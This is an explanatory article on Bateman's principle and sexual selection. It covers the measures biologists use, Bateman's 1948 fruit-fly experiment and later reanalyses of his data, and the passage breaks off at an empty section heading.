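# Bateman's principle and the evidence that sexual selection is stronger in males

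## What Bateman's principle says and how it is measured

Bateman's principle is the idea that males compete harder for mates than females do because the number of offspring varies more among males and depends more on how many mates they get. The English geneticist Angus John Bateman argued for this in 1948, based on an experiment with fruit flies. His paper became one of the foundations of evolutionary biology, but biologists still disagree about whether he was right, both about flies and about animals in general.

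The answer matters beyond flies because some writers trace men's striving for dominance to this kind of selection. That explanation has brought the principle into the argument that AI will not seek power because it did not evolve.

### From Darwin to three principles

Charles Darwin proposed sexual selection to account for traits such as large antlers and bright plumage, which do not help survival and may harm it. Sexual selection is selection that arises from competition for mates or for their eggs or sperm. Darwin thought it acted mostly on males. Fromonteil, Marie-Orleach and colleagues (2023), in *Sexual selection in females and the evolution of polyandry*, quote his description of a constant struggle between males for females, and of a female who is "less eager than the male" and often tries to escape him. They also point out that Darwin knew of birds in which females court and males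 choose, a fact later readers tended to forget. He could not explain why males usually court and females usually choose.

Bateman attributed the stronger selection on males to a difference in sex cells. Eggs are larger and fewer than sperm, a difference biologists call anisogamy, and the female is defined as the sex that makes the larger cells. Bateman reasoned that a female can have only as many offspring as she has eggs, and that one mate normally provides enough sperm to fertilize them all. A male has sperm to spare, so his offspring are limited by the number of eggs he can fertilize, which increases with each additional mate. Bateman expected selection to produce an "undiscriminating eagerness" in males and a "discriminating passivity" in females, and he thought this pattern was almost universal.

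Few biologists noticed Bateman's paper for two decades. Snyder and Gowaty (2007), in *A Reappraisal of Bateman's Classic Study of Intrasexual Selection*, credit Geoffrey Parker (in 1970) and Robert Trivers (in 1972) with rediscovering it. Trivers extended the argument from eggs to what he called parental investment, which includes producing eggs, pregnancy, feeding and guarding. He argued that the sex that invests less competes for the sex that invests more. Males usually invest less, but in some pipefishes and seahorses the male carries the brood and provides all the care, and females compete for males.

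In 1994 the evolutionary biologist Stevan Arnold set out Bateman's conclusions as three principles, in the form that most later studies test:

1. Males vary more than females in their number of offspring.
2. Males vary more than females in their number of mates.
3. The number of offspring rises more steeply with the number of mates in males than in females.

The third principle is central to the argument because Bateman took the steeper male slope to be the cause of competition among males. He took the wide spread in their number of mates to be a sign of that competition. This distinction is easy to miss because people often use "Bateman's principle" to mean only the first principle, the wider spread in males' offspring number. A large spread in offspring number can have many causes besides competition for mates.

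### From sex cells to slopes

Bateman's argument from anisogamy to the third principle was short and verbal. Lehtonen (2022) supplied the mathematics in *Bateman gradients from first principles*. In the simplest of his three models, animals pair off and release their sex cells into a nest, but one unusual individual attracts several partners. A single equation gives the number of fertilisations for either sex, and the sexes differ only in the number of cells each individual releases.

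The result follows from simple bookkeeping. Every fertilisation uses up one egg and one sperm, so

number of eggs × chance per egg = number of sperm × chance per sperm.

Suppose a female releases 10 eggs and a male releases 10,000 sperm. If fertilisation is efficient, nearly every egg is fertilised, but a sperm's chance of success cannot exceed one in a thousand. If a second male joins the nest, the female gains almost no offspring because her eggs already had enough sperm. If a second female joins instead, she adds 10 eggs and the first male's offspring roughly double. The number of eggs and sperm alone can therefore produce a steep slope of offspring on mates in males and a flat one in females, without any assumptions about eagerness, choosiness or care.

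Lehtonen's other two models add competition between the sperm of different males, and then fertilisation inside the female's body. The male slope stays steeper than the female slope as long as fertilisation is efficient, although it becomes less steep when everyone in the population has more mates. If sperm seldom meet eggs, the two slopes become more similar in animals that fertilise outside the body. In animals that fertilise inside the body, the female slope can even become the steeper one, provided that sperm do not outnumber eggs by too much. This is because a female who mates again raises the concentration of sperm around her eggs, whereas a male who mates again only spreads his sperm more thinly. Lehtonen concludes that Bateman's reasoning was broadly correct but that a steeper male slope is not inevitable.

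A model that shows anisogamy can produce the slopes does not show that it does so in a given species. *Degree of anisogamy is unrelated to the intensity of sexual selection* (2021) compared 64 species, and its results suggest that a greater difference between egg and sperm does not mean stronger selection. The two results may be compatible, because once a male has enough sperm for every egg in reach, more sperm should change little.

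A slightly larger sex cell is also a much smaller investment than the months of care that many mothers provide. Fromhage and Jennions (2016), in *Coevolution of parental investment and sexually selected traits drives sex-role divergence*, note that sex cells usually account for a tiny part of the difference in parental investment. The traditional explanation was that a small initial difference grew because the sex that cared more gained by caring even more, and the sex that competed more gained by competing even more. Fromhage and Jennions objected that this mostly redescribed the pattern, and built models to test whether it would happen. When only the duration of care could evolve, selection determined the total care per brood but not how the parents divided it. When competitive traits could evolve too, the sex that began by caring more could end up caring alone. This supports the traditional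 explanation, although shared care returns when the benefits of having two parents are strong enough.

### Why the averages cannot differ

None of the three principles is about averages, and for good reason. Each offspring has one mother and one father. If a population produces 40 young, its females have produced 40 between them and its males have also produced 40. Divide both totals by the same number of individuals and the means are equal. The same goes for mates, since each pairing adds one partner to a male's count and one to a female's. Jennions and Fromhage (2017), in *Not all sex ratios are equal*, call this the Fisher condition; "the equal-means rule" is a plainer name. In symbols,

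number of males × mean offspring per male = number of females × mean offspring per female.

If a population has twice as many females as males, the average male has twice as many offspring as the average female. This does not hold for some insects, including ants, bees and wasps, because their males hatch from unfertilised eggs and have no father.

Comparisons of the average number of offspring per male and per female depend on which individuals are counted. Fromhage and Jennions show that the sex ratio at maturity is the one that matters for lifetime offspring number. If equal numbers of males and females reach maturity and the males then die faster, the surviving males will breed at a higher rate, but the average for all males that matured will still equal the female average. A researcher who counts only the survivors, or only the males that became fathers, will therefore wrongly conclude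 that males have more offspring on average than females.

This rule can be used to check data. If every offspring has two parents but a study assigns significantly more offspring to fathers than to mothers, or the reverse, its counts are wrong. *Bateman's Data* (2020) applies this check to Bateman's own fly data.

The rule puts no limit on how unevenly the males share their total. In an invented group of four males and four females with 40 young, the first male sires 25 young with three females. The second has 10 young with two partners, the third has 5 with one, and the fourth has no young or partners. The females have 12, 10, 10 and 8 young, with two, two, one and one partners. Both sexes average 10 young and 1.5 partners, but both numbers vary more among the males.

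### The four measures

Biologists use four numbers to put such differences on a common scale. They calculate these from two counts, reproductive success (the number of offspring an individual produces by a stated age) and mating success (the number of mates it has).

The opportunity for selection, written *I*, is the variance in reproductive success divided by the square of its mean. Because selection works through differences in offspring number, this ratio limits how strong selection can be. However closely a trait such as body size is correlated with reproductive success, selection cannot shift the trait's average within a generation by more than the square root of *I*, in standard deviations of the trait. A high value of *I* is not evidence that any trait affected reproductive success, because *I* can be high without any selection if the differences in offspring number are due to luck.

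The opportunity for sexual selection, Is, is calculated the same way for mates, as the variance in mating success divided by the square of its mean. If Is is zero, everyone has the same number of mates and nobody has won or lost any competition for them. A high Is does not establish that anybody has, because mating success can also vary by chance. McDonald, Edmunds and colleagues (2025), in *A male-biased sex ratio increases the opportunity for precopulatory sexual selection*, tested for the effect of chance in groups of eight fruit flies by randomly reassigning the observed matings 10,000 times for each sex ratio. Chance alone could explain why males' mating success varied more in groups where they outnumbered females.

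The Bateman gradient is the slope in the third principle:

Bateman gradient = covariance of mates and offspring ÷ variance in mates.

Arnold and Duvall (1994), in *Animal Mating Systems*, defined this slope as the "sexual selection gradient", and other biologists later named it after Bateman. In the invented group, the slope is 8 offspring per additional mate for males and 2 for females. To compare species that lay thousands of eggs with species that bear one calf, researchers usually divide each individual's numbers of offspring and mates by the averages for its sex. *Sex peptide receptor-regulated polyandry modulates the balance* explains that a gradient of 1 then means 1% more mates goes with 1% more offspring.

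The Bateman gradient measures only a correlation between number of mates and number of offspring. Most studies observe how many mates animals have rather than assigning mates by experiment, so a confounder, meaning a trait that affects both numbers, will distort the slope. *Diagnosing confounded Bateman gradients* (Sanghvi, Henshaw and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that matters for any argument about dominance. Dominant males may get more mates and also mate with females that are more fertile, so some of their additional offspring come from their partners' fertility rather than from having more partners. Causation can also run in reverse. If males prefer females with many eggs, those females will have more mates because they are fertile, and a positive slope for females will be weak evidence that they benefit from mating again.

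The slope also depends on how mates are counted. Some researchers watch the animals and count the partners with whom each one copulates, which gives copulatory mating success. Others test the young and count only the partners with whom an individual had offspring, which gives genetic mating success. Fromonteil and colleagues report that the genetic count inflates the slope in both sexes. A partner has to leave at least one offspring to be counted, so having more offspring can make an individual appear to have had more mates. Including individuals that never mated also steepens the slope, since they have no offspring. Even a perfectly measured slope reveals little about whether mates are scarce. If mates are easy to find, an individual may gain a great deal from each one and still have no need to compete.

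The Jones index combines the gradient with the spread in mates:

Jones index = Bateman gradient × √Is.

Jones (2009), in *On the Opportunity for Sexual Selection, the Bateman Gradient*, derived the index in two steps. First, selection through number of mates acts on a trait only to the extent that the trait is associated with having more mates. When the trait is measured in standard deviations, this association can be no larger than the standard deviation of relative mating success, √Is. Second, multiplying by the gradient converts the advantage in mates into an advantage in offspring. The index is therefore the most that selection through number of mates can shift any trait in one generation, in standard deviations, before accounting for inheritance. Actual selection may be weaker, and any error in the gradient carries over to the index.

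For the invented group the four measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for selection, I | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Opportunity for sexual selection, Is | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Bateman gradient, after dividing by the means | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Jones index | 0.89 | 0.10 |

Real data seldom fit the principle neatly. In *No evidence of male-biased sexual selection in a snake* (2020), the opportunity for sexual selection (Is) was 0.069 for males and 0.284 for females, so females varied more in their number of mates, if anything. The Bateman gradient was steeper for males (0.588) than for females (0.151), but neither gradient differed reliably from zero. The Jones index was 0.155 for males and 0.080 for females, and the difference was not reliable.

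The published snake values also show that the index is the gradient times the square root of Is, because they do not fit the formula without the root. Without it, the male index would be 0.041 and the female index 0.043, so the female index would be higher instead of the male. Some online copies of papers omit the root, including copies of the articles by Fromonteil and colleagues and by McDonald and colleagues. *Selection Against Hybrids Maintains Genetic Divergence Between Populations* (2026), on a coastal fish, also gives the index as the gradient times Is.

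## Bateman's fruit-fly experiment of 1948

Bateman had none of these four measures when he published *Intra-sexual selection in Drosophila* in 1948. He worked at the John Innes Horticultural Institution, then in Merton, Surrey, and wanted to know whether selection was stronger among males or females. *Bateman's Data*, which draws on his laboratory notes, attributes his approach to the influence of Ronald Fisher, an English statistician and geneticist. Fisher had argued in 1930 that selection raises fitness faster when inherited fitness varies more. Bateman took this to mean that the sex whose number of offspring varied more should be under stronger selection.

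To measure that spread, he had to know how many offspring each fly had and with how many partners. A biologist today would test the young flies' DNA, but in the 1940s the only way to identify an insect's parents was to use parents carrying mutations that would be visible in their young.

### Bottles and markers

Bateman put virgin fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*) into small milk bottles, either five males with five females or three with three. He left them together for three or four days and then discarded them. When their offspring emerged as adults, he examined each one for mutations. He therefore measured reproductive success by the number of offspring that survived to adulthood.

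Every parent carried one marker, a dominant mutation that no other fly in its bottle had. Bateman used ten of these mutations, and most were easy to see. Flies with Plum had brown eyes, flies with Curly had wings that bent upward, flies with Stubble had short, thick bristles, and flies with Microcephalous had small eyes or none. A dominant mutation is visible in a fly with only one copy of it. Each parent had one copy of its marker and one normal copy of the same gene, partly because seven of the ten mutations kill a fly that inherits two copies.

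A parent with one copy passes its marker to half its young on average. Whether a young fly inherits its mother's marker has no bearing on whether it inherits its father's, so the chance of inheriting both is a half times a half, or a quarter. The same multiplication gives a quarter for each of the other combinations:

| | Father's marker present | Father's marker absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Mother's marker present** | 1/4: reveals both parents | 1/4: reveals only the mother |
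| **Mother's marker absent** | 1/4: reveals only the father | 1/4: reveals neither parent |

A young fly with curly wings and brown eyes, for example, showed that the Curly female had mated with the Plum male. Only offspring with both parents' markers could show who had mated with whom, so Bateman used this quarter of the young to count each fly's mates. To count each parent's offspring, he included every young fly that carried that parent's marker, whether or not it also carried the other parent's. This gave him about half of each parent's true total, which is enough to compare relative numbers if the same proportion is missing for everyone.

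Bateman recorded no matings and did not watch the flies court, fight or refuse one another. *Bateman's Data* reports that the laboratory notes contain no observations of behaviour. His count of mates is what later biologists call genetic mating success.

Even a mating that produced a few offspring could go undetected. If a pair had four young, the chance that none carried both markers was (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. The chance fell to about 6% with ten young and about 0.3% with twenty. The method was therefore much more likely to miss pairs with few or no young than pairs with many.

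All these fractions also depend on the markers being harmless to the offspring that inherit them. Bateman stated this assumption, but Gowaty, Kim and Anderson (2012), in *No evidence of sexual selection in a repetition of Bateman's classic study*, found that many offspring with two markers die before they can be counted. Bateman also knew that a marker might affect mating. Females of a related species use their wings to fend off males, and he noted that curled wings could make this harder.

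### Six series

Bateman ran the bottles in six series and changed several things from one to the next. Snyder and Gowaty reconstructed the design from his paper:

| Series | Bottles | Flies of each sex per bottle | Days together | Origin of the flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | Ordinary laboratory cultures |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 | Ordinary laboratory cultures |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 4 | Ordinary laboratory cultures |
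| 4 | 17 | 3 | 3 | Crossed to an inbred strain for 3 generations |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 | Crossed to an inbred strain for 6 generations, then to a second strain |
| 6 | 16 | 3 | 3 | Crossed to an inbred strain for 15 generations, then to a second strain |

In series 1 Bateman mixed flies that were one, three and six days old in the same bottle, while in series 2 all the flies in a bottle were the same age. This let him check how much age affected the number of offspring, and it mattered much more for females than for males. In series 3 he reduced the number of flies to three of each sex because some of the ten mutations were hard to tell apart when they occurred together.

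From series 4 onward, Bateman tried to remove inherited differences other than the markers. Crossing marked flies to an inbred strain over successive generations replaces most of their other genes with those of the strain, until the flies are nearly identical except for the marker and the genes close to it. In series 5 and 6, he then crossed them to a second inbred strain so that they would not have two identical copies of almost every gene. Removing inherited differences made the comparison of individual flies cleaner, but Snyder and Gowaty object that sexual selection works on those differences, most of which Bateman had removed.

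As another precaution, Bateman swapped the markers between the sexes in the last three series. In some bottles the males carried Plum, Hairless and Stubble and the females carried Curly, Curly-Lobe and Microcephalous, and in others it was the other way round. If Microcephalous made a fly a poor breeder, it would then reduce breeding by females in one set of bottles and by males in the other. In series 5 he also moved the flies to a fresh container every day to see how females used the sperm of different males over time.

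Sources differ on how many flies were used. The table adds up to 64 bottles and 220 flies of each sex, but Snyder and Gowaty give 215. The laboratory notes probably explain the difference, because they contain only four bottles for series 1 instead of five. Each of these bottles held five pairs, so one fewer gives 63 bottles and 215 flies of each sex. Bateman's statistical test for series 1 has 19 degrees of freedom, which also fits 20 flies of each sex rather than 25. So 220 appears to be the number in the published design and 215 the number he analysed. By either count the experiment was very large for its time, and the notes record more than 20,000 young flies.

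### One bottle worked through

Bateman printed the full counts for a single bottle as an example. It came from series 6 and held three males and three females, which produced 459 young. Of these, 86 carried both parents' markers, 138 carried only the mother's, 125 carried only the father's and 110 carried neither. The letters below are added for convenience:

| Fly | Mates | Offspring with its marker |
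|---|---|---|
| Male A | 1 | 29 |
| Male B | 3 | 105 |
| Male C | 2 | 77 |
| Female D | 3 | 90 |
| Female E | 2 | 79 |
| Female F | 1 | 55 |

Only one set of pairings fits these numbers. Male B had offspring with all three females, and female D had offspring with all three males. Those five pairs include A's only mate (D) and F's only mate (B), so the sixth pair is C and E.

The males have 211 counted offspring in total and the females have 224, although the true totals must be the same under the equal-means rule. The counts differ because 138 young showed only a mother's marker and 125 only a father's, a gap that chance can easily produce.

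The number of mates is simple to compare. Both sexes have the values 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2. The squared distances from the mean are 1, 0 and 1. Bateman calculated a variance by dividing the sum of these squares by one less than the number of flies, which gives 2 ÷ 2 = 1. (The invented group of eight in the previous section was a complete population, so its variances used the full number.) Dividing by the square of the mean gives the opportunity for sexual selection:

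Is = 1 ÷ 2² = 0.25 for males and for females.

The males average 70.3 offspring with a variance of 1,477, and the females average 74.7 with a variance of 320. Dividing each variance by the square of its mean gives an opportunity for selection (*I*) of 0.30 for males and 0.06 for females.

For the Bateman gradient, compare the flies with three mates and one mate. Male B had 76 more offspring than male A and two more mates, which is 38 offspring per additional mate. Female D had 35 more than female F, or 17.5 per additional mate. (The fly with two mates sits exactly at the mean number of mates, so it does not affect the slope.) To put both slopes on a relative scale, multiply by the mean number of mates and divide by the mean number of offspring:

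males: 38 × 2 ÷ 70.3 = 1.08

females: 17.5 × 2 ÷ 74.7 = 0.47.

The Jones index is the relative gradient times the square root of Is, which is 0.5 for both sexes.

| Measure | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for selection, *I* | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Opportunity for sexual selection, Is | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bateman gradient, after dividing by the means | 1.08 | 0.47 |
| Jones index | 0.54 | 0.23 |

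In this bottle the first and third principles hold and the second does not. Males varied more than females in number of offspring, though not in number of mates, because each additional mate went with more offspring for a male than for a female. Looking at Is alone would therefore be misleading here. Fromonteil and colleagues cite a simulation study in which the Jones index outperformed both Is and the gradient as a measure of selection before mating.

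Six flies are too few to support much more than this. If male A's count had been 40 higher, the relative gradient for males would have fallen below the one for females. Still, the female line was not flat in this bottle. The female with three mates had 64% more offspring than the female with one, even though the bottle belongs to one of the two series Bateman used for his graph showing that females gained nothing from additional mates.

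### What Bateman found

Bateman reported his results for nine groups of bottles, because he split series 4, 5 and 6 according to which sex carried which markers. The variances he published were as follows:

| Group | Mates, females | Mates, males | Offspring, females | Offspring, males | Male ÷ female, offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.51 | 475 | 1,378 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.48 | 184 | 735 | 4.0 |
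| 3 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 859 | 2,433 | 2.8 |
| 4, first part | 0.13 | 0.48 | 215 | 464 | 2.2 |
| 4, second part | 0.23 | 0.85 | 455 | 1,368 | 3.0 |
| 5, first part | 0.27 | 0.45 | 985 | 1,604 | 1.6 |
| 5, second part | 0.39 | 0.93 | 209 | 1,700 | 8.1 |
| 6, first part | 0.27 | 0.96 | 993 | 2,798 | 2.8 |
| 6, second part | 0.38 | 0.55 | 277 | 1,098 | 4.0 |

Males varied more than females in every group, both in number of mates and in number of offspring. The ratio of male to female variance in offspring number ranged from 1.6 to 8.1. Since the sexes must have the same mean number of offspring, this is roughly the ratio of their opportunities for selection. Bateman considered the difference in offspring number statistically significant in eight of the nine groups, although Snyder and Gowaty later found errors in his tests. He did not test the difference in number of mates.

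Much of the spread among males came from those with no offspring. By Bateman's count, 21% of males and only 4% of females had none, or about 45 males and 9 females out of 215 of each. Under the equal-means rule, the eggs that those 45 males did not fertilise went to other males and raised their totals.

The consistency across nine groups is the strongest part of the 1948 results. It held in outbred and inbred flies, in large and small groups, and regardless of which sex carried which markers. However, it cannot identify a cause. A male might have no offspring because a rival drove him off, because females refused him, because his marker made him clumsy, or because he happened not to meet a receptive female in three days. Bateman would have recorded zero offspring in each case, but only the first two involve sexual selection in Darwin's sense.

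### Two graphs

To show that males' offspring number depended more on how many mates they had, Bateman plotted average fertility (his word for the number of offspring) against number of mates, separately for males and females. He drew two such graphs, one for series 1 to 4 and one for series 5 and 6. Setting the fertility of females with one mate at 1, the results for females were:

| Females with | Series 1 to 4 | Series 5 and 6 |
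|---|---|---|
| One mate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two mates | 1.42 | 0.91 |
| Three mates | 2.17 | 1.09 |

In the first four series, females with two mates had 42% more offspring than females with one, and females with three mates had more than twice as many. In the last two series, additional mates made almost no difference for females. Male fertility rose with the number of mates in both sets of series.

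The second graph became the famous one. It shows what the argument from eggs and sperm predicts, a rising line for males and a level line for females. Snyder and Gowaty, following an earlier review by Zuleyma Tang-Martinez and Brandt Ryder, list well-known textbooks that reprint it, including *An Introduction to Behavioural Ecology* by John Krebs and Nicholas Davies. Arnold also reprinted it in one of his 1994 papers on Bateman's principles. But the graph uses only series 5 and 6, the smaller part of the data. By the count of 215 females, those series had 72 and series 1 to 4 had 143.

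Bateman gave little reason for separating the series. He wrote that series 5 and 6 "differed somewhat from the rest" and mentioned that their flies came from crosses with inbred strains, but so did the flies in series 4, which he put in the other graph. In his defence, series 5 and 6 were a real subgroup, because their flies had gone through more generations of crossing and then an additional cross to a second strain. But the series also differed in the number of flies per bottle and the number of days. Dividing them by either would have been just as reasonable and would have produced different graphs. Snyder and Gowaty call his justification illegitimate, and he does seem to have chosen the division after seeing the results.

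The choice between the two graphs matters because they support claims of different strength. Bateman concluded that the correlation between number of mates and fertility was stronger in males, which is compatible with some gain for females. Later readers took from him the simpler claim that a female gains nothing from a second mate, which only the second graph supports.

The first graph is also weak evidence that females benefit from more mates, because a confounder such as age could have produced the slope. Series 1 to 4 included females between one and six days old, and the older ones could have had more time to mate and more eggs ready to lay. In series 6, every fly was three days old. The counting method also biases the slope upward, because a female with many young had more chances to produce the double-marker offspring that revealed each mate.

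The short trials could also have hidden a benefit to females of mating more than once. Female fruit flies store sperm, and three or four days may be too little time for a single male's sperm to run low. If females that mate once do run short later, a longer experiment would have produced a steeper female line. These problems bias the results in opposite directions, and no one can tell from the published averages which was larger.

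### From flies to nearly every species

Bateman expected his result to hold far beyond fruit flies because eggs and sperm differ in almost every species with separate sexes. He allowed for exceptions in a few very primitive organisms and in strictly monogamous species with equal numbers of males and females, where there would be no competition for mates.

Bateman's explanation was plausible, and the later mathematics of anisogamy gives it some support, but the experiment did not test it. All the flies belonged to one species, so the size and number of their eggs and sperm did not vary in a way that could show an effect. Bateman's theory predicted the steep male line, but several other theories would predict it too, including one in which females need longer than males before they are ready to mate again.

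Bateman's conclusions about temperament went further beyond the data. He attributed "undiscriminating eagerness" to males and "discriminating passivity" to females, but he had recorded no behaviour. The offspring could have been the same whether females sought out several males or males pestered them into mating.

Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder (2009), in *Bateman's principles and human sex roles*, report that Bateman also applied his argument to humans, expecting the difference in sex cells to produce more competition among men than among women. He had allowed an exception for monogamous species, but he argued that humans had not always been monogamous and that the sex difference might therefore persist "as a relic".

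This remark has little to do with the flies. Selection can leave traits behind after the conditions that favoured them have gone, but to apply that to men, one would have to show that their ancestors differed much more in number of mates than monogamous men do, and that the resulting eagerness was heritable and slow to disappear. Bateman offered no evidence for either claim. The idea is also hard to refute with data on living people. Even if men and women in a monogamous society vary equally in offspring number, a supporter of the idea can still maintain that men inherited a stronger urge to compete.

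## Rechecking Bateman's published figures

Bateman's statistics went largely unchecked until 2007, when Snyder and Gowaty reviewed them while preparing to repeat his experiment. They praised his approach as groundbreaking but criticized later biologists for citing it without looking closely. They concluded that his results were unreliable and that random mating could have produced similar variances without any competition among males.

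### Errors in the counts

By the equal-means rule, the fathers and mothers in Bateman's bottles should have averaged the same number of offspring. Snyder and Gowaty found equal means in only one of the six series, and males had the higher mean in six of the nine groups. The totals would have matched if Bateman had counted only offspring that showed both parents' markers, but he also counted those that showed only one. Because variances tend to rise with means, overcounting males' offspring would also exaggerate how much males varied in offspring number.

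This bias is too small to explain most of the difference in variance. In most of Bateman's groups, males' variance was at least 2.8 times females'. Multiplying every male's count by a given factor multiplies the variance by the square of that factor. In the bottle counts that *Bateman's Data* later published, males' mean exceeded females' by at most 26% in any bottle, which would make males' variance about 1.59 times as large.

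The age of the flies is a more serious problem. Male fruit flies can mate at one day old, but Snyder and Gowaty cite evidence that females do not mature until about four days old. Some of Bateman's females were one day old when he put them in bottles for three days, so they would have matured just as the trial ended. They would have had time for one mating at most, which would have reduced how much females varied in their number of mates. Yet many of them did produce young, which Snyder and Gowaty suggest could have come from forced matings.

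However, immaturity cannot be the whole explanation. *Bateman's Data* gives variances for six bottles in which all the flies were six days old at the start. In five of them, males varied more than females in number of offspring.

The arithmetic errors matter least. Snyder and Gowaty found three errors in Bateman's eighteen variances for number of mates and attributed two to rounding. Correcting the errors lowers the ratio of male to female variance from 3.6 to 3.0 in the first part of series 6 and raises it from 3.4 to 3.5 in series 2.

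### Flies or bottles

Bateman's significance tests treated each fly as an independent data point, but flies in the same bottle are not independent. The males share one supply of eggs, so the more eggs one male fertilizes, the fewer are left for the others. Statisticians call the mistake of treating such flies as independent pseudoreplication, and it makes evidence look stronger than it is.

The strength of Bateman's tests depends on their degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind each variance. Bateman used the number of flies of one sex minus one. Snyder and Gowaty repeated the tests using the number of bottles minus one. The table gives both, along with a third count for comparison. P is the probability of a ratio at least this large if the sexes did not really differ.

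| Group | Male ÷ female variance, offspring | Flies minus one | Within bottles | Bottles minus one | P, using bottles minus one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 19 | 16 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 44 | 36 | 8 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 26 | 18 | 8 | 0.081 |
| 4, first part | 2.2 | 23 | 16 | 7 | 0.166 |
| 4, second part | 3.0 | 26 | 18 | 8 | 0.07 |
| 5, first part | 1.6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 5, second part | 8.1 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0.059 |
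| 6, first part | 2.8 | 23 | 16 | 7 | 0.097 |
| 6, second part | 4.0 | 23 | 16 | 7 | 0.045 |

When the degrees of freedom are set to the number of bottles minus one, only two of the nine ratios for offspring number are significant at the 5% level, down from Bateman's eight. Snyder and Gowaty also report only two significant ratios for number of mates.

Their count, bottles minus one, is probably too low. It would be right if each bottle supplied a single number, but Bateman's variances describe differences among the three or five flies of each sex in a bottle. Suppose someone measures nine families of three brothers to learn how much brothers differ in height. Subtracting each family's average leaves two independent differences per family, or 18 in all. That is between the 8 given by families minus one and the 26 given by treating all 27 brothers as unrelated.

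The "within bottles" column applies this reasoning to the flies. With those degrees of freedom, seven of the nine ratios would be significant. This check is rough because Bateman seems to have calculated his variances across all the flies in a group, not bottle by bottle. The test also assumes that offspring numbers follow a bell curve, which they don't when many males have no young and a few have dozens.

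Snyder and Gowaty also tested the nine results together using Ronald Fisher's method, which combines the P values from separate tests so that several moderately small ones can add up to strong evidence. Even with their own strict count, males varied significantly more than females in both number of mates (P below 0.005) and number of offspring (P below 0.001). A cruder check supports the same conclusion. Males varied more in all nine groups, and the chance of that would be 1 in 512 if neither sex really varied more.

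Later critics claimed more than the reanalysis supports. Roughgarden and Akçay (2009) wrote that three critiques, including Snyder and Gowaty's, had "thoroughly discredited" Bateman's studies. The reanalysis undermines most of his individual significance tests, but males still varied more than females overall. Snyder and Gowaty did not think this vindicated Bateman, because combining the tests does not correct for harmful markers or unequal counts.

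### One graph instead of two

Instead of plotting series 5 and 6 separately, as Bateman had, Snyder and Gowaty put all six series on one graph and fitted a straight line for each sex:

females: offspring = 12.95 + 20.83 × mates

males: offspring = 5.4 + 28.5 × mates.

Both slopes differ clearly from zero, with 95% confidence intervals of 13.0 to 28.6 offspring per mate for females and 21.2 to 35.9 for males. Snyder and Gowaty write that if Bateman had drawn a single graph, he could have claimed the first evidence that females benefit from polyandry (mating with several males).

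The overlap between the two intervals does not show that the slopes are equal. The male slope is steeper by 7.7 offspring per mate, and treating the two estimates as independent gives an interval of roughly −3 to 18 for the difference. The pooled data are therefore compatible with either no sex difference or a large one, but they are evidence against a slope of zero for females.

When the series are pooled, part of each slope reflects differences between series rather than between flies in the same bottle. In the bottles that *Bateman's Data* lists, females averaged 12 to 25 counted offspring in series 2 and 53 to 81 in series 5, where they also tended to have more mates. Because the sexes must have equal means, the differences between series are nearly the same for males and females, so they tend to make the two slopes more alike. A straight line also assumes that a second mate adds as many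 offspring as the first, although the dispute is about whether the second adds any.

Snyder and Gowaty also divided the data differently, separating the outbred flies (series 1 to 3) from the inbred ones (series 4 to 6). The number of offspring per female kept rising with her number of mates in the outbred flies but appeared to level off in the inbred ones. They suggest that a female may gain little from a second mate who is genetically almost identical to the first, though this idea can't be tested with Bateman's data.

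### What luck alone would produce

The ecologist William Sutherland raised another objection in 1985. He accepted that males varied more in number of mates but denied that this was evidence of competition. His argument started from the time an animal needs after mating before it will mate again, which is longer in female fruit flies than in males.

Imagine a bottle of three males and three females in which each female mates twice, a day and a half apart. Each time she takes whichever male she happens to meet, and the males are ready again almost at once. No male is stronger or more attractive than another. A female meets the same male twice a third of the time and so has one partner; otherwise she has two. A male can end up with anywhere from no partners to three, and his chance of mating at least once with any given female is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. Over many such bottles, the variances in number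 of partners are

females: 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22

males: 3 × 5/9 × 4/9 = 0.74.

Males vary more than three times as much as females, even though there has been no competition. If males must wait as long as females, each male can mate only once per round, so every round produces three separate couples and the variance is 0.22 for both sexes.

In 1987 Stephen Hubbell and Leslie Johnson extended the argument to whole lifetimes, in which chance also affects how long each animal lives. They concluded that a measure of selection should use only the variance beyond what chance would produce.

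Snyder and Gowaty applied this idea to Bateman's bottles with a computer simulation. Simulated flies mated with any available partner they met, without choice or rivalry. Males waited 1 hour between matings and females 36 hours. They ran 1,000 populations for each combination of group size and duration that Bateman had used. On average, males' variance in number of mates was 3.14 times females' in the simulation and 2.87 times in Bateman's data, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.69). The real flies varied more than the simulated ones in one comparison, but it involved the females in series 1 and 2 rather than males.

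Snyder and Gowaty chose the 36-hour wait to fit the number of matings they inferred from Bateman's results, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. The ratio is very sensitive to that choice. If the simulated females waited more than three days, each would have exactly one partner, their variance would be zero and the ratio would be infinite. The match also cannot rule out competition, since a mixture of luck and rivalry could produce the same ratio. The simulation does show that a threefold difference in variance is not, by itself, evidence of competition among males.

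The same problem affects comparisons between populations. Jennions, Kokko and Klug (2012), in *The opportunity to be misled in studies of sexual selection*, imagined a species in which 10% of males have a keener sense of smell and are twice as likely as other males to find a female. They simulated one population with 1,000 females and 500 males, and another with the numbers reversed. These males got about 18% of the matings in both, so selection on sense of smell was equally strong. Yet the opportunity for sexual selection (Is) was 0.57 where females were plentiful and 2.07 where they were scarce. If mating success had exactly matched males' ability to find females, with no luck involved, Is would have been 0.07 in both.

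A larger sample would not have helped, because the extra variance arises from males having whole numbers of mates. When there are few females per male, many males get no mate by chance. Jennions and colleagues therefore recommend measuring selection on particular traits, or at least comparing the observed variance with the variance expected under random mating. Krakauer and colleagues (2011) had defended Iₛ partly because a researcher may fail to measure the trait that matters, and a high value would still indicate that selection could be strong.

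### Why females wait longer

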